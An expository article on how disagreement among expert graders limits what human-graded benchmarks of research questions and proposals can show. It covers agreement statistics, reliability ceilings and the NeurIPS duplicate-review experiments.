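# Expert agreement as a limit on grading research questions and proposals

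## What is graded, and how agreement between graders is measured

A human-graded benchmark is a test of AI systems whose correct answers or scores come from human judgement. Researchers use such tests for abilities that no computer program can mark, such as posing a good research problem. Suppose an AI system writes a one-paragraph research question asking whether remote work slows the promotion of junior staff because managers see less of what they do. Of two experienced management scholars who read it, one calls it excellent because the mechanism is specific and employers would act on the answer. The other calls it weak because she thinks earlier work has come so close that another study would change nobody's mind. Neither has misread the paragraph. The benchmark's builders still have to give it a score, so they must decide which grade to believe or how to interpret the two together.

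### Questions, proposals and papers

The two scholars graded problem formulations, which are statements of what to investigate and why, judged by experts before any results exist. A formulation can be a research question, the framing of one, or a proposal that builds on it. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which deals with AI-assisted research in information theory, divides formulation into identifying a question, delimiting its scope and explaining why an answer would matter. It credits an AI system with originating a problem only if the system finds the question from broad guidance, rather than rewording a human's question, and argues for its novelty and significance before anyone selects it.

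The framing of a research question can matter as much as its topic. A scientist may treat an unexpected observation as a failed prediction, a puzzle about causes or a measurement error. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) points out that these framings can call for different experiments. Under some of them, no feasible experiment would settle the question.

Studies of expert judgement ask graders to assess three kinds of object: bare research questions, proposals and finished papers. A bare research question is presented only with its framing. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, made such items by cutting published articles down to the core question and its theoretical framing, removing methods, results and the names of authors and journals. A proposal adds a method, so graders can also judge whether the plan would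 answer the question and whether the applicants could carry it out. A finished paper adds results. Graders can check a proof, rerun an analysis or compare the conclusions with the data, and so discover some of their own mistakes. Because of these differences, evidence about grading one kind of object should be applied to another with care. Graders have more information about a finished paper than about a bare question, which may bring their grades closer together, but they also have more to disagree about.

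Neither a bare research question nor a proposal has an answer key. The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon distinguished well-structured problems, which have clear goals and clear criteria for success, from ill-structured ones, which people have to formulate before they can solve them. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) applies his distinction to research and argues that much of the difficulty lies in working out which problems deserve attention. An examiner can write down the solution to a set problem in mathematics, but would have to carry out a proposal to learn whether it was any good. In *LitPivot* (2026), which presents a tool for refining research ideas, expert raters therefore graded only how well each idea drew on the relevant literature, not its feasibility or impact.

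Even a completed project would not provide a complete answer key for grading its research question. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that a useful scientific question should, among other things, concern something unresolved, be answerable in principle, be specific enough to guide an investigation and be important enough to justify the resources. A grader can look up whether earlier work has settled a question, but not whether the question deserves two years of a laboratory's budget. The same paper describes importance as partly a social matter.

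So benchmark builders fall back on the experts' grades. The gold label is the answer that a benchmark treats as correct for an item. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, describe the usual ways of getting one label from several people: an expert adjudicates, the graders discuss the item until they agree, or the majority wins. Some builders drop the disputed items. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts a single gold label where people largely agree, for example on whether an image contains a bird, but objects to it where several answers are plausible, for example on whether a comment is toxic. The question about remote work looks more like the toxic comment. Averaging "excellent" and "weak" would give it a middling grade that neither scholar gave. A majority vote would require a third scholar, and the gold label would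 then depend on who was chosen.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is the degree to which graders give identical grades, while reliability is the degree to which their grades tell the items apart. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* finds that researchers often blur this distinction. If one expert grades five proposals 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a more generous colleague grades them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the two never agree, but they separate the proposals in the same way. Two experts who grade every proposal "fair" always agree, but their grades don't distinguish between the proposals at all.

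Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the items rather than from the graders. It is also the expected correlation between two interchangeable graders. Specialists in text annotation often use "reliability" more loosely, to mean whether other people with the same instructions would reproduce the labels.

Validity, which is separate from agreement, is how far a grade measures the quality it is meant to measure. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, compare graders to witnesses of an event, who may share a prejudice and so agree on something false. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), people choosing between two chatbot answers tend to prefer the one with fake references or richer formatting, whether or not it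 is correct, and language models do the same. Graders who share this bias would agree more often because of it. Similarly, two scholars from the same school of thought might both mark down a research question because it belongs to a rival school, and their agreement would raise the measured reliability.

Researchers report agreement far more readily than validity because measuring agreement requires only a second grader. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, explains that when annotators have nothing to check the labels against, they check whether the labelling process is reproducible, which is necessary for correct labels but does not guarantee them. Developers of automated graders, the language models that score items in place of people, also rely on agreement. They usually defend their graders by showing a correlation with human judgement, but *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025)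 objects that the human judgements may themselves not be valid. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found five papers that gave no reliability figure for their gold labels, and others whose human coders had reached only low or moderate agreement.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest statistic is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be very misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. In a hypothetical set of 100 proposals, two experts working separately each recommend ten for funding.

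| | B recommends | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommends | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| A rejects | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The experts agree on 84 proposals out of 100, which sounds respectable. But suppose that each had drawn the ten recommendations from a hat. Both would then reject a given proposal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would recommend it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so luck alone would make them agree on 82. Cohen's kappa expresses the observed agreement beyond luck as a fraction of the most that anyone could reach:

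$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

Here P_o is the observed agreement rate and P_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts' ten favourites have two proposals in common, while random picks would have one in common on average. If each expert had recommended fifty proposals and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68.

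Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, collect tables of this type. In three of them the raters agree on 90% of the items, but kappa is 0.74, 0.44 and −0.05. They regard the low values as a defect of kappa and recommend the B-statistic, a measure Bangdiwala devised, which stays close to the raw agreement rate in lopsided tables. For the hundred proposals above it would be 0.82. That fairly describes how often the two experts agree, but it is a poor guide to whether they can pick out good proposals. Kappa is a better guide to that, though it is sensitive to small changes in the ratings. If the experts had shared three favourites instead of two, kappa would have doubled to 0.22.

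Cohen's kappa applies to two graders and estimates chance agreement from how often each one gives each rating. Oddly, this means that kappa can be higher when the graders have different standards, even if they agree on the same share of items. In two more of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, the raters agree on 60% of the items. Kappa is 0.17 when both say yes to 60 items in 100, but 0.26 when one says yes to 60 and the other to only 30, because less agreement is expected by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject Cohen's kappa partly for this reason, since a systematic difference between graders should lower the measured agreement.

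Fleiss' kappa avoids most of the problem. It accepts any number of graders, counts the pairs who agree on each item, and calculates chance agreement from all their verdicts pooled. For the mismatched raters, it gives 0.19 instead of 0.26. Authors often call either coefficient just "kappa".

Kappa values between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret. Computational linguists tend to accept labels with a kappa above 0.8, and sometimes above 0.67. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman interpret kappa using a deliberately crude model, in which graders always agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones. Kappa then roughly estimates the share of easy items. If two people label 1,000 items, agree on 900 and use both labels equally often, kappa is 0.8, but they agreed by chance on about 100 of the 900, and plausibly on as many as 125. Guesswork may therefore account for one in seven agreed labels in a data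 set that passes the usual threshold. A data set with a lower kappa can still yield cleaner labels if only the unanimous ones are kept. With five annotators and a kappa of only about 0.64, the 660 items on which all five agree have at most 5% noise.

### Ordered grades and numerical scores

Kappa in its basic form treats every mismatch alike: "excellent" against "good" costs as much as "excellent" against "weak". Krippendorff's alpha takes the distance between the grades into account. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement,

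$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement to expect by chance, with each mismatch weighted by the squared distance between the two grades. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 at chance level. It accommodates any number of graders and tolerates gaps in the data, a convenience when experts have time for only a few proposals each.

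The weighting can greatly change a panel's measured agreement. Suppose two experts each sort 100 proposals into four ordered grades, with 25 proposals in each grade. They give the same grade to 25 proposals, grades one step apart to 50, and grades two steps apart to 25. Chance would also produce 25 exact matches, so kappa is zero. But the experts never give the same proposal the top and bottom grades, which random grading would do for about 12 or 13 proposals. Alpha is higher because it takes the size of each disagreement into account. The average squared distance between the experts' grades is (50 × 1 + 25 × 4) / 100 = 1.5, compared with 2.5 for random grading, so alpha is about 0.40.

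Real panels show this gap. Gong and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.047 and an ordinal alpha of 0.307 for the same expert grades, and infer that the experts shared a coarse sense of quality but drew the boundaries between grades in different places. They may well be right, but experts with identical boundaries and large random errors would produce similar figures. The gap also appears where agreement is much better. In Hayes and Krippendorff's worked example, five people's ratings of 40 newspaper articles give an alpha of 0.48 if the four scale points are treated as unrelated categories and 0.76 if they are treated as ranks.

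For numerical scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. In grading, that means the variance between proposals divided by the sum of that variance and the variance the graders add. Of its two main versions, absolute agreement counts a grader's general severity or generosity as error, while consistency ignores it. For the five proposals that one expert graded 1 to 5 and the other 2 to 6, only the absolute-agreement version would count the second expert's greater generosity as error.

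| Statistic for the same ten grades | Value |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, grades as numbers | 0.80 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.83 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |

Comparing a figure of 0.3 from one study with 0.6 from another is therefore little help in judging which panel agreed more, unless both are the same statistic. Authors have some choice about which statistic to emphasize. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts assessed 75 add-on skills for medical research agents. They chose the same rank for 37.3% of the skills and came within one rank for 74.7%, while the intraclass correlation of their scores was 0.30 and their weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.27. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts voted on pairs of research ideas. Their pairwise agreement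 on overall quality was 56.8%, not far above a coin toss, while their alpha was about 0.60.

The same agreement statistic can vary with the mix of items being graded. Artstein describes a study in which four annotators rated the coherence of a computer character's replies on a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.786 over all the replies but only 0.097 over the evasive ones, which made up about half of the total. The annotators could tell evasive replies from direct answers but could hardly tell one evasive reply from another. A benchmark that mixed serious proposals with obviously bad ones would get a high alpha for the same reason, even if its experts could not choose among the serious ones.

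## How disagreement limits what a grade can show

When experts disagree, even a perfect judge cannot match their grades perfectly, because the grades contain some error. Psychologists studying tests of mental ability worked out how to calculate this shortfall at the start of the twentieth century. Their reasoning also applies to research proposals, though some of its assumptions need more care there.

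### What a grade is made of

The psychologists' model treats a grade as true quality plus error. True quality has a narrow meaning here: it is the average grade that an item would get from an endless supply of graders like those on the panel. If a whole profession overrates proposals on a fashionable topic, the overrating is part of their true quality. Error is everything that separates one grader's verdict from that average, and it has three parts:

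$$\text{grade} = \text{true quality} + \text{leniency} + \text{grader-by-item difference} + \text{residual noise}$$

Leniency is a grader's habit of marking everything up or down. A grader-by-item difference is a lasting opinion about one item, such as the second scholar's view that the question about remote work is too close to earlier work, which she would presumably still hold next month. Residual noise is whatever would change if she graded the same question again, perhaps because she was tired the first time or had just read something brilliant. *Consistency is Key* (2023) tested for this noise by having people label the same texts twice, and found them inconsistent with themselves in all four language tasks.

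Suppose that true quality accounts for 30% of the variance in a set of grades, leniency for 10%, grader-by-item differences for 35% and noise for 25%. If each proposal goes to a different grader, the reliability of a grade is 0.30. If the same graders mark every proposal, leniency no longer affects the comparison, so reliability rises to 30/90, or 0.33. If one grader marked the whole set twice, her two sets of marks would correlate at (30 + 35)/90, or 0.72, because her lasting opinions of particular proposals would appear in both. An expert can therefore be rightly confident that she would reach the same verdict again, even though a colleague's verdict remains hard to predict.

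It is debatable whether a lasting difference of opinion, like the one between the two management scholars, should count as error. Treating both opinions as deviations from an average makes sense if a benchmark is meant to predict the field's overall view. But if the field has two camps, this makes less sense, because the average taken as a question's "true quality" then depends on how many graders come from each camp.

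### From reliability to a ceiling

Write σ_q² for the variance of true quality and σ_e² for the variance of all the error together. Reliability is then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If two graders' errors are unrelated to each other and to the quality of the items, their grades share only true quality, so the covariance between the grades is σ_q². Dividing this covariance by the variance of a grade gives the correlation between the grades, which is r.

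Now replace one of the graders with a perfect judge, who reports true quality with no error at all. The covariance is still σ_q², but the judge's grades have a standard deviation of only σ_q. The correlation is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}} = \sqrt{r}$$

If two graders' scores correlate at r = 0.3, a perfect judge's scores would correlate with a single grader's at √r, or about 0.55. This ceiling is well above 0.3 because only the single grader's scores contain error. Psychologists call √r the index of reliability. *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* (Traub, 1997) traces the name to a remark by Truman Kelley, who wanted to know how closely the grade on a forty-word spelling test would track a pupil's true ability to spell.

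A similar limit applies when researchers check grades against a criterion, an outside measure of quality such as later citations. The criterion has its own reliability, r_c, and error on either side shrinks the correlation. This shrinking is called attenuation:

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{r \times r_c}$$

Apart from sampling error, observed validity can't exceed √(r × r_c), because no true correlation exceeds 1. Suppose that citations measure a finished project's influence with a reliability of 0.6. Single grades with a reliability of 0.3 could then correlate with citations at no more than √0.18, or about 0.42, even if quality and influence were the same thing. If the true correlation between quality and influence were 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.21 and might well conclude that the experts were poor judges.

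Charles Spearman published the formula in 1904 and used it in reverse, to estimate a true correlation from an observed one. Traub describes the dispute that followed with Karl Pearson. Pearson had found that brothers correlate at about 0.5 in both mental and physical characteristics, and Spearman, correcting for measurement error, put the mental figure at 0.8. Pearson replied that the formula must be wrong, since it sometimes gave correlations above 1. He added that if two people observing the same thing correlated at only 0.22, as in one of Spearman's examples, Spearman must have hired "the most incompetent observers", instructed them badly or picked a characteristic that invited guessing. Anyone whose expert graders correlate at 0.22 has to consider the same explanations. Spearman was right about the formula, however. Sampling error can push a corrected correlation above 1, and he recommended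 recording such values as 1.

Spearman (1910) defended the correction by arguing that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends on how efficiently somebody measured the two things. That is a good reason to correct when the question is whether experts can recognize promising research at all, but a poor one when a funder has to act on the grades. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* repeats a warning that the correction changes neither the quality of the measures nor their predictive power. A funder who has one grade per proposal therefore gets only the predictive power of the uncorrected correlation, 0.21.

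The ceiling is also uncertain because it is calculated from an estimate of r. If two graders correlate at 0.3 over fifty proposals, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.02 to 0.53, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.73.

### Averaging several graders

Averaging the grades of k experts leaves true quality as it was and divides the variance of independent errors by k. The reliability of the average follows directly:

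$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in the same issue of a journal in 1910. With r = 0.3 and four graders it gives 1.2/1.9, or 0.63, and the ceiling rises from 0.55 to 0.79.

| Reliability of one grade | Ceiling, 1 grader | 2 graders | 4 graders | 10 graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
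| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The first few extra graders help most. At a reliability of 0.3, going from one grader to four raises the ceiling by 0.25, and the next six add only 0.11.

A study of street photographs shows the whole calculation on real ratings. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, tested a model that predicts how safe a street will feel to somebody walking along it. They collected 3,669 ratings of 494 images, an average of 7.4 per image, and compared the model's predictions with each image's mean rating. To estimate the reliability of those means, they repeatedly divided the raters of each image into two random halves and correlated the halves' averages. The correlation was 0.356. Using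 the Spearman–Brown formula to go from half the raters to all of them gives a reliability of 0.525, and so a ceiling of about 0.72. (The paper prints 0.737, which is slightly more than the square root of 0.525.)

The model's correlation with the mean ratings was 0.262. Dividing that by the ceiling of 0.72 puts its true correlation at 0.36, so disagreement among the raters explains some of the low score, but the model was also missing most of what the raters agreed on. Parkinson and colleagues also estimated the reliability of a single rating at about 0.14, which implies a ceiling of 0.37 and allows a check on the theory. The model's correlation with individual ratings should be about 0.36 × 0.37, or 0.13, and the observed value was 0.125.

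The ceiling is higher than a typical expert's performance, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose four graders have a reliability of 0.3 each, which gives their average a reliability of 0.63. If a fifth, equally reliable expert is compared with that average, both sets of grades contain error, and the expected correlation is √(0.3 × 0.63), or 0.44. A perfect judge would reach √0.63, or 0.79. A model that reached 0.60 would therefore do better than the typical expert but still fall well short of the ceiling. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, report both quantities. They correlate each rater with the mean of all the others to show how a typical person does, and take the square root of the averaged ratings' reliability to show how well a model could do. Studies that report only one "human baseline" often don't make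 clear which of the two it is.

### Errors that graders share

All of this assumes that graders err independently. Brown challenged the assumption in 1910, arguing that errors of measurement were not random, and proposed a way to test it. Spearman replied the same year that his correction applied only to "accidental" errors. If illness lowered someone's scores on two tests, he argued, the remedy was a better experiment. The organizers of an expert panel have fewer remedies, because their graders often trained in the same departments and read the same journals. The graders may also all be misled by the same confident prose.

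Suppose two graders correlate at 0.5, but merit accounts for only 0.3 of this and a shared bias toward polished writing accounts for the other 0.2. The formula gives a ceiling of √0.5, or 0.71. A judge who saw only merit would reach just √0.3, or 0.55, while a judge who shared the graders' bias could reach the full 0.71. Adding graders would not solve the problem, because as the panel grew, the biased judge's ceiling would approach 1 and the impartial judge's would approach only √(0.3/0.5), or 0.77.

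The model defines true quality as whatever the graders would say on average, so by that definition nothing has gone wrong. But a benchmark builder who cares about merit would be rewarding the wrong judge. An automated grader trained on the panel's verdicts could easily learn the panel's weakness along with its insight, so a score close to the ceiling is good evidence that the grader predicts the panel, and weaker evidence that it can recognize good research.

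### Pairwise comparisons

In a pairwise comparison, an expert picks the better of two items, and the ceiling becomes a percentage. Suppose that one item in each pair is truly better and that every grader, working independently, finds it with probability p. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A perfect judge always picks the better item, and so matches a given grader with probability p. Solving for p gives the ceiling in terms of the agreement rate:

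$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

If graders agree on 77% of pairs (A = 0.77), then 2A − 1 is 0.54 and its square root is 0.73. Setting 2p − 1 equal to 0.73 gives p, the perfect judge's agreement with a grader, a ceiling of about 87%. This is the square-root rule again, because when the two verdicts are equally common, 2A − 1 and 2p − 1 are the two rates of agreement corrected for chance.

When the gold label is the majority vote of three graders, it is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, and the ceiling is higher still.

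| Agreement between two graders | Ceiling against one grader | Ceiling against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 66% | 73% |
| 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 70% | 82% | 91% |
| 77% | 87% | 95% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

These figures depend on every pair being equally hard, which is never quite true. If half the pairs are obvious and the other half are toss-ups, graders agree on all of the first half and 50% of the second, so A is 75%. The formula then gives a ceiling of 85%, but a perfect judge would match a grader on all the obvious pairs and half the toss-ups, or 75% overall. Taking the majority vote of three graders wouldn't help, because on toss-ups the majority is as random as a single grader's choice.

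Real sets of pairs lie between these two cases. As long as most graders are right about each pair, the ceiling against a single grader is at least the agreement rate A and at most the value from the formula. For 77% agreement, the ceiling is between 77% and 87%.

The lower limit also fails when pairs mislead most graders. If every expert always picks the better-written proposal, and that proposal is the better one in 60% of pairs, the experts agree every time. The formula therefore gives a ceiling of 100%, but a judge who always picked the proposal with more merit would match the experts on only 60% of pairs.

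### Human agreement as a supposed upper bound

A model can agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other, because a comparison between two people contains both people's errors, while a comparison between a model and a person need contain only one person's. Many researchers nevertheless treat the agreement between two people as the most that a model can achieve. They reason that if humans can't agree with each other more than 75% of the time, a machine can't agree with them more often than that. Lecture slides from UMass Amherst present this claim as "the conventional view".

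Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the claim's origin. They found six papers on language processing that stated it outright, some by prominent researchers, but none cited a source. A professional literature-search service could not find one either. They then searched for counterexamples and found 20 systems, described in six papers, that had scored higher than the agreement between the people who labelled the data. The tasks included picking out medical terms in clinical notes, spotting lies in recordings of trials and detecting misplaced stress in the German of French speakers. The median agreement was 0.75, and the systems' median score was 0.836.

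Twenty systems are enough to refute the claim that no system can score above its annotators' agreement, but they give little idea of how often this happens, because Boguslav and Cohen selected systems that had done so. Some of the comparisons are also uneven. Most of the systems' scores were F1, which combines the share of a system's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. The agreement figures were often kappas, which correct for chance, while F1 does not. The two are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is in marking the boundaries of names in a text. But chance agreement is high in a choice between "lying" and "truthful", so an F1 above the annotators' kappa is not very impressive there.

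*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) avoided both difficulties by simulating the annotators and using the same statistic to measure the model's agreement with them and their agreement with each other. Each item was a single number, and the higher the number, the more likely an annotator was to label the item "yes". Two annotators with identical tendencies each labelled half of a training set of 1,000 items, and both labelled a test set of 100. A simple statistical model learned from the training labels and predicted the test labels. Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the annotators. Kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 between the annotators.

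The model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other because it always chose the likelier label. If two annotators each have a 70% chance of answering "yes" to an item, they agree on it 58% of the time, but a model that always answers "yes" agrees with either of them 70% of the time. The square-root rule would allow a kappa of √0.16, or 0.40, and the model's 0.35 is a little lower because the items varied in difficulty. A judge who knew the annotators' tendencies exactly would also have averaged about 0.35, so the model did as well as possible.

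In a second, more realistic experiment, Richie and colleagues varied how much the annotators differed in leniency and how random their answers were, and had them consider a second variable that was hidden from the model. In some runs the model's answers were random too. The model came out ahead on average in 46 of the 54 combinations. Differences in leniency widened its lead, because its standard fell between those of the two annotators, which put it closer to each of them than they were to each other. When the model answered without randomness, it lost in only one of 27 cases, in which the annotators were almost free of noise, equally lenient, and gave the hidden variable a lot of weight.

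That last case may be the most relevant one for judging research. An expert who rejects a proposal because she remembers an unpublished failed attempt is using information that a model lacks. The simulations show conditions under which models can beat human agreement, but the researchers chose those conditions, so the 46 wins don't show how often they occur in practice. The model was also trained and tested on labels from the same two annotators, so it learned what they had in common, which would include any prejudice they shared.

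In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write grading criteria for long research reports produced by AI systems. For each of 5,651 pairs of reports, three experts from a pool of 16 chose the better one. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. A language model that applied the generated criteria picked the experts' preferred report in 65.68% of the test pairs. The researchers call 71.4% a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels and conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs rather than the model's limitations.

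But 71.4% measures how often one expert agrees with another, and the gold labels were majority votes of three experts, which contain less error than one expert's verdicts. If all the pairs were equally hard, each expert would pick the better report about 83% of the time, and a perfect judge would match the majority vote on about 92% of pairs. The model would then be 26 points below the ceiling, compared with the less than six points reported in the paper. The paper's figure is right only in the extreme case where the experts all correctly pick the better report on 43% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 57%.

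The truth is probably between these two cases. Lv and colleagues removed weak reports before the grading and kept the two best for each query, so many of their pairs may well have been close calls. Two more experts per pair would help to settle this, because all five would agree on about 46% of pairs in the coin-toss case and about 39% if the pairs were equally hard. Without such data, the ceiling could be anywhere from 71% to 92%, and the model's remaining error could be due mostly to ambiguity or mostly to flaws in the model.

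Setting the ceiling too low can also waste data. Richie and colleagues give the example of word-similarity tests, in which a program estimates how closely related two words are. By 2015, programs had matched the level of agreement between people on the existing tests. The developers of a new test, SimLex-999, took this to mean that programs could not improve further on the old ones, and paid for new annotations. If agreement was not the limit, some of the old tests could have remained useful.

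A model that exceeds the human agreement rate may be more accurate than the humans, but proving it takes further assumptions. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) compare an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy with a lower bound on the model's. Two annotators agree at least as often as they are both right, so if annotators tend to be right on the same items, their average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their agreement rate. For 71.4% agreement, that limit is 84.5%. The model's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the majority label, provided that when the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to repeat the same mistake. Under these assumptions, a model that matched the majority on 90% of pairs would be more accurate than the average expert. Using this test, Xu and colleagues conclude that some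 models had already surpassed people at classifying the sentiment of a text. The second assumption is hard to defend for research proposals, because a model that learned from experts' verdicts may repeat the mistakes that most experts make.

Low agreement is still a problem for a benchmark. In Boguslav and Cohen's data, systems tended to score higher on tasks where people agreed more. The rank correlation was 0.81 among the 20 systems that beat human agreement and 0.65 among the rest. *SemClinBr*, an account of labelling Brazilian clinical notes, quotes an earlier team's sensible view that agreement indicates how hard a task is but doesn't limit how well a system can score.

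The real ceiling, √r, can also be very low. If a benchmark has one grader per proposal and a reliability of 0.1, a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with the grades at 0.32. A model whose judgements had a true correlation of 0.8 with quality would correlate with the grades at 0.25, and one at 0.5 would correlate at 0.16. The difference between a superb judge and a mediocre one shrinks from 0.3 to less than 0.1, which a test with a few dozen proposals would have little chance of detecting.

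## Conference papers reviewed twice

In practice, the ceiling depends on how much experts agree, and the most direct evidence comes from computer science conferences that review some papers twice. The organizers randomly choose about a tenth of submissions and send each one to two committees that work independently. Comparing the committees' decisions shows how often the decision on a paper would change if the conference repeated its whole review process, including reviewer discussion and author replies, with different people.

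### The NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, has run this experiment twice. In 2014, the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, drew 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random for two committees to review separately. They split the reviewers at random, but divided the area chairs, who oversee each paper's reviews and recommend a decision, by hand so that both groups covered the necessary expertise. Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, Lawrence predicted 20%, and the median guess on a public forecasting site was around 30%. Four papers dropped out, and Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report the results for the other 166 in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*.

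| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, so Cortes was almost exactly right. If they had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 38.7%. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.259/0.387, or about 0.33.

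The result still surprised many researchers, because they looked at the accepted papers. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers, and Committee 2 rejected 21 of them. A rerun would therefore have replaced about half the conference programme, while random selection would have replaced about three-quarters. Overall agreement looks better because each committee rejected most papers, and 101 of the 123 matching decisions were rejections. "Half" is a rough figure because there were so few acceptances, and Cortes and Lawrence put the share of accepted papers that would be accepted again between 38% and 64%.

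By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers suspected that reviewing had become more random. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers. They gave each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split the chairs and reviewers at random between two copies. Unlike the area chairs in 2014, the committees did not know about the duplicates. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone found a fatal flaw.

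| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Reviewing had not become noticeably more random by 2021, but the lower disagreement rate that year does not show that it had improved. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these count as rejections by both committees. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves them out and gets a disagreement rate of 26.6%. Kappa is then about 0.31.

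These figures describe whole committees. A single reviewer is less reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula can be used in reverse to estimate how much less. If the average scores from two committees of three reviewers correlate at 0.55, one reviewer's score has a reliability of about 0.29. For 2021, Huang calculates 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers per paper, which seems to have been usual, and 0.32 if it had three. A perfect judge's scores would therefore correlate with a single reviewer's at only 0.51 to 0.57.

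*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses a much larger collection of reviews, covering 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, and finds that independent reviewers rank a pair of papers in the same order 61.0% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between two reviewers, which is similar to the earlier value.

### Less agreement at the top

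The NeurIPS committees agreed least about which papers were the best. In 2021, one set of committees picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other set picked 25, but only three papers were picked by both. Area chairs had marked which decisions could move up or down a grade, so Beygelzimer and colleagues could work out what would have happened at other acceptance rates.

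| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Committees disagree | Accepted papers that the other committee leaves out | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 88.8% | 0.08 |
| All except doubtful acceptances | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 0.25 |
| The actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% | 0.34 |
| Doubtful rejections added | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 0.35 |

In the strictest case, kappa falls almost to zero, and disagreement falls to 5.4% only because two committees that reject nearly everything can disagree on only a few papers. (The paper prints 5.8%, but its table of counts gives 5.4%.)

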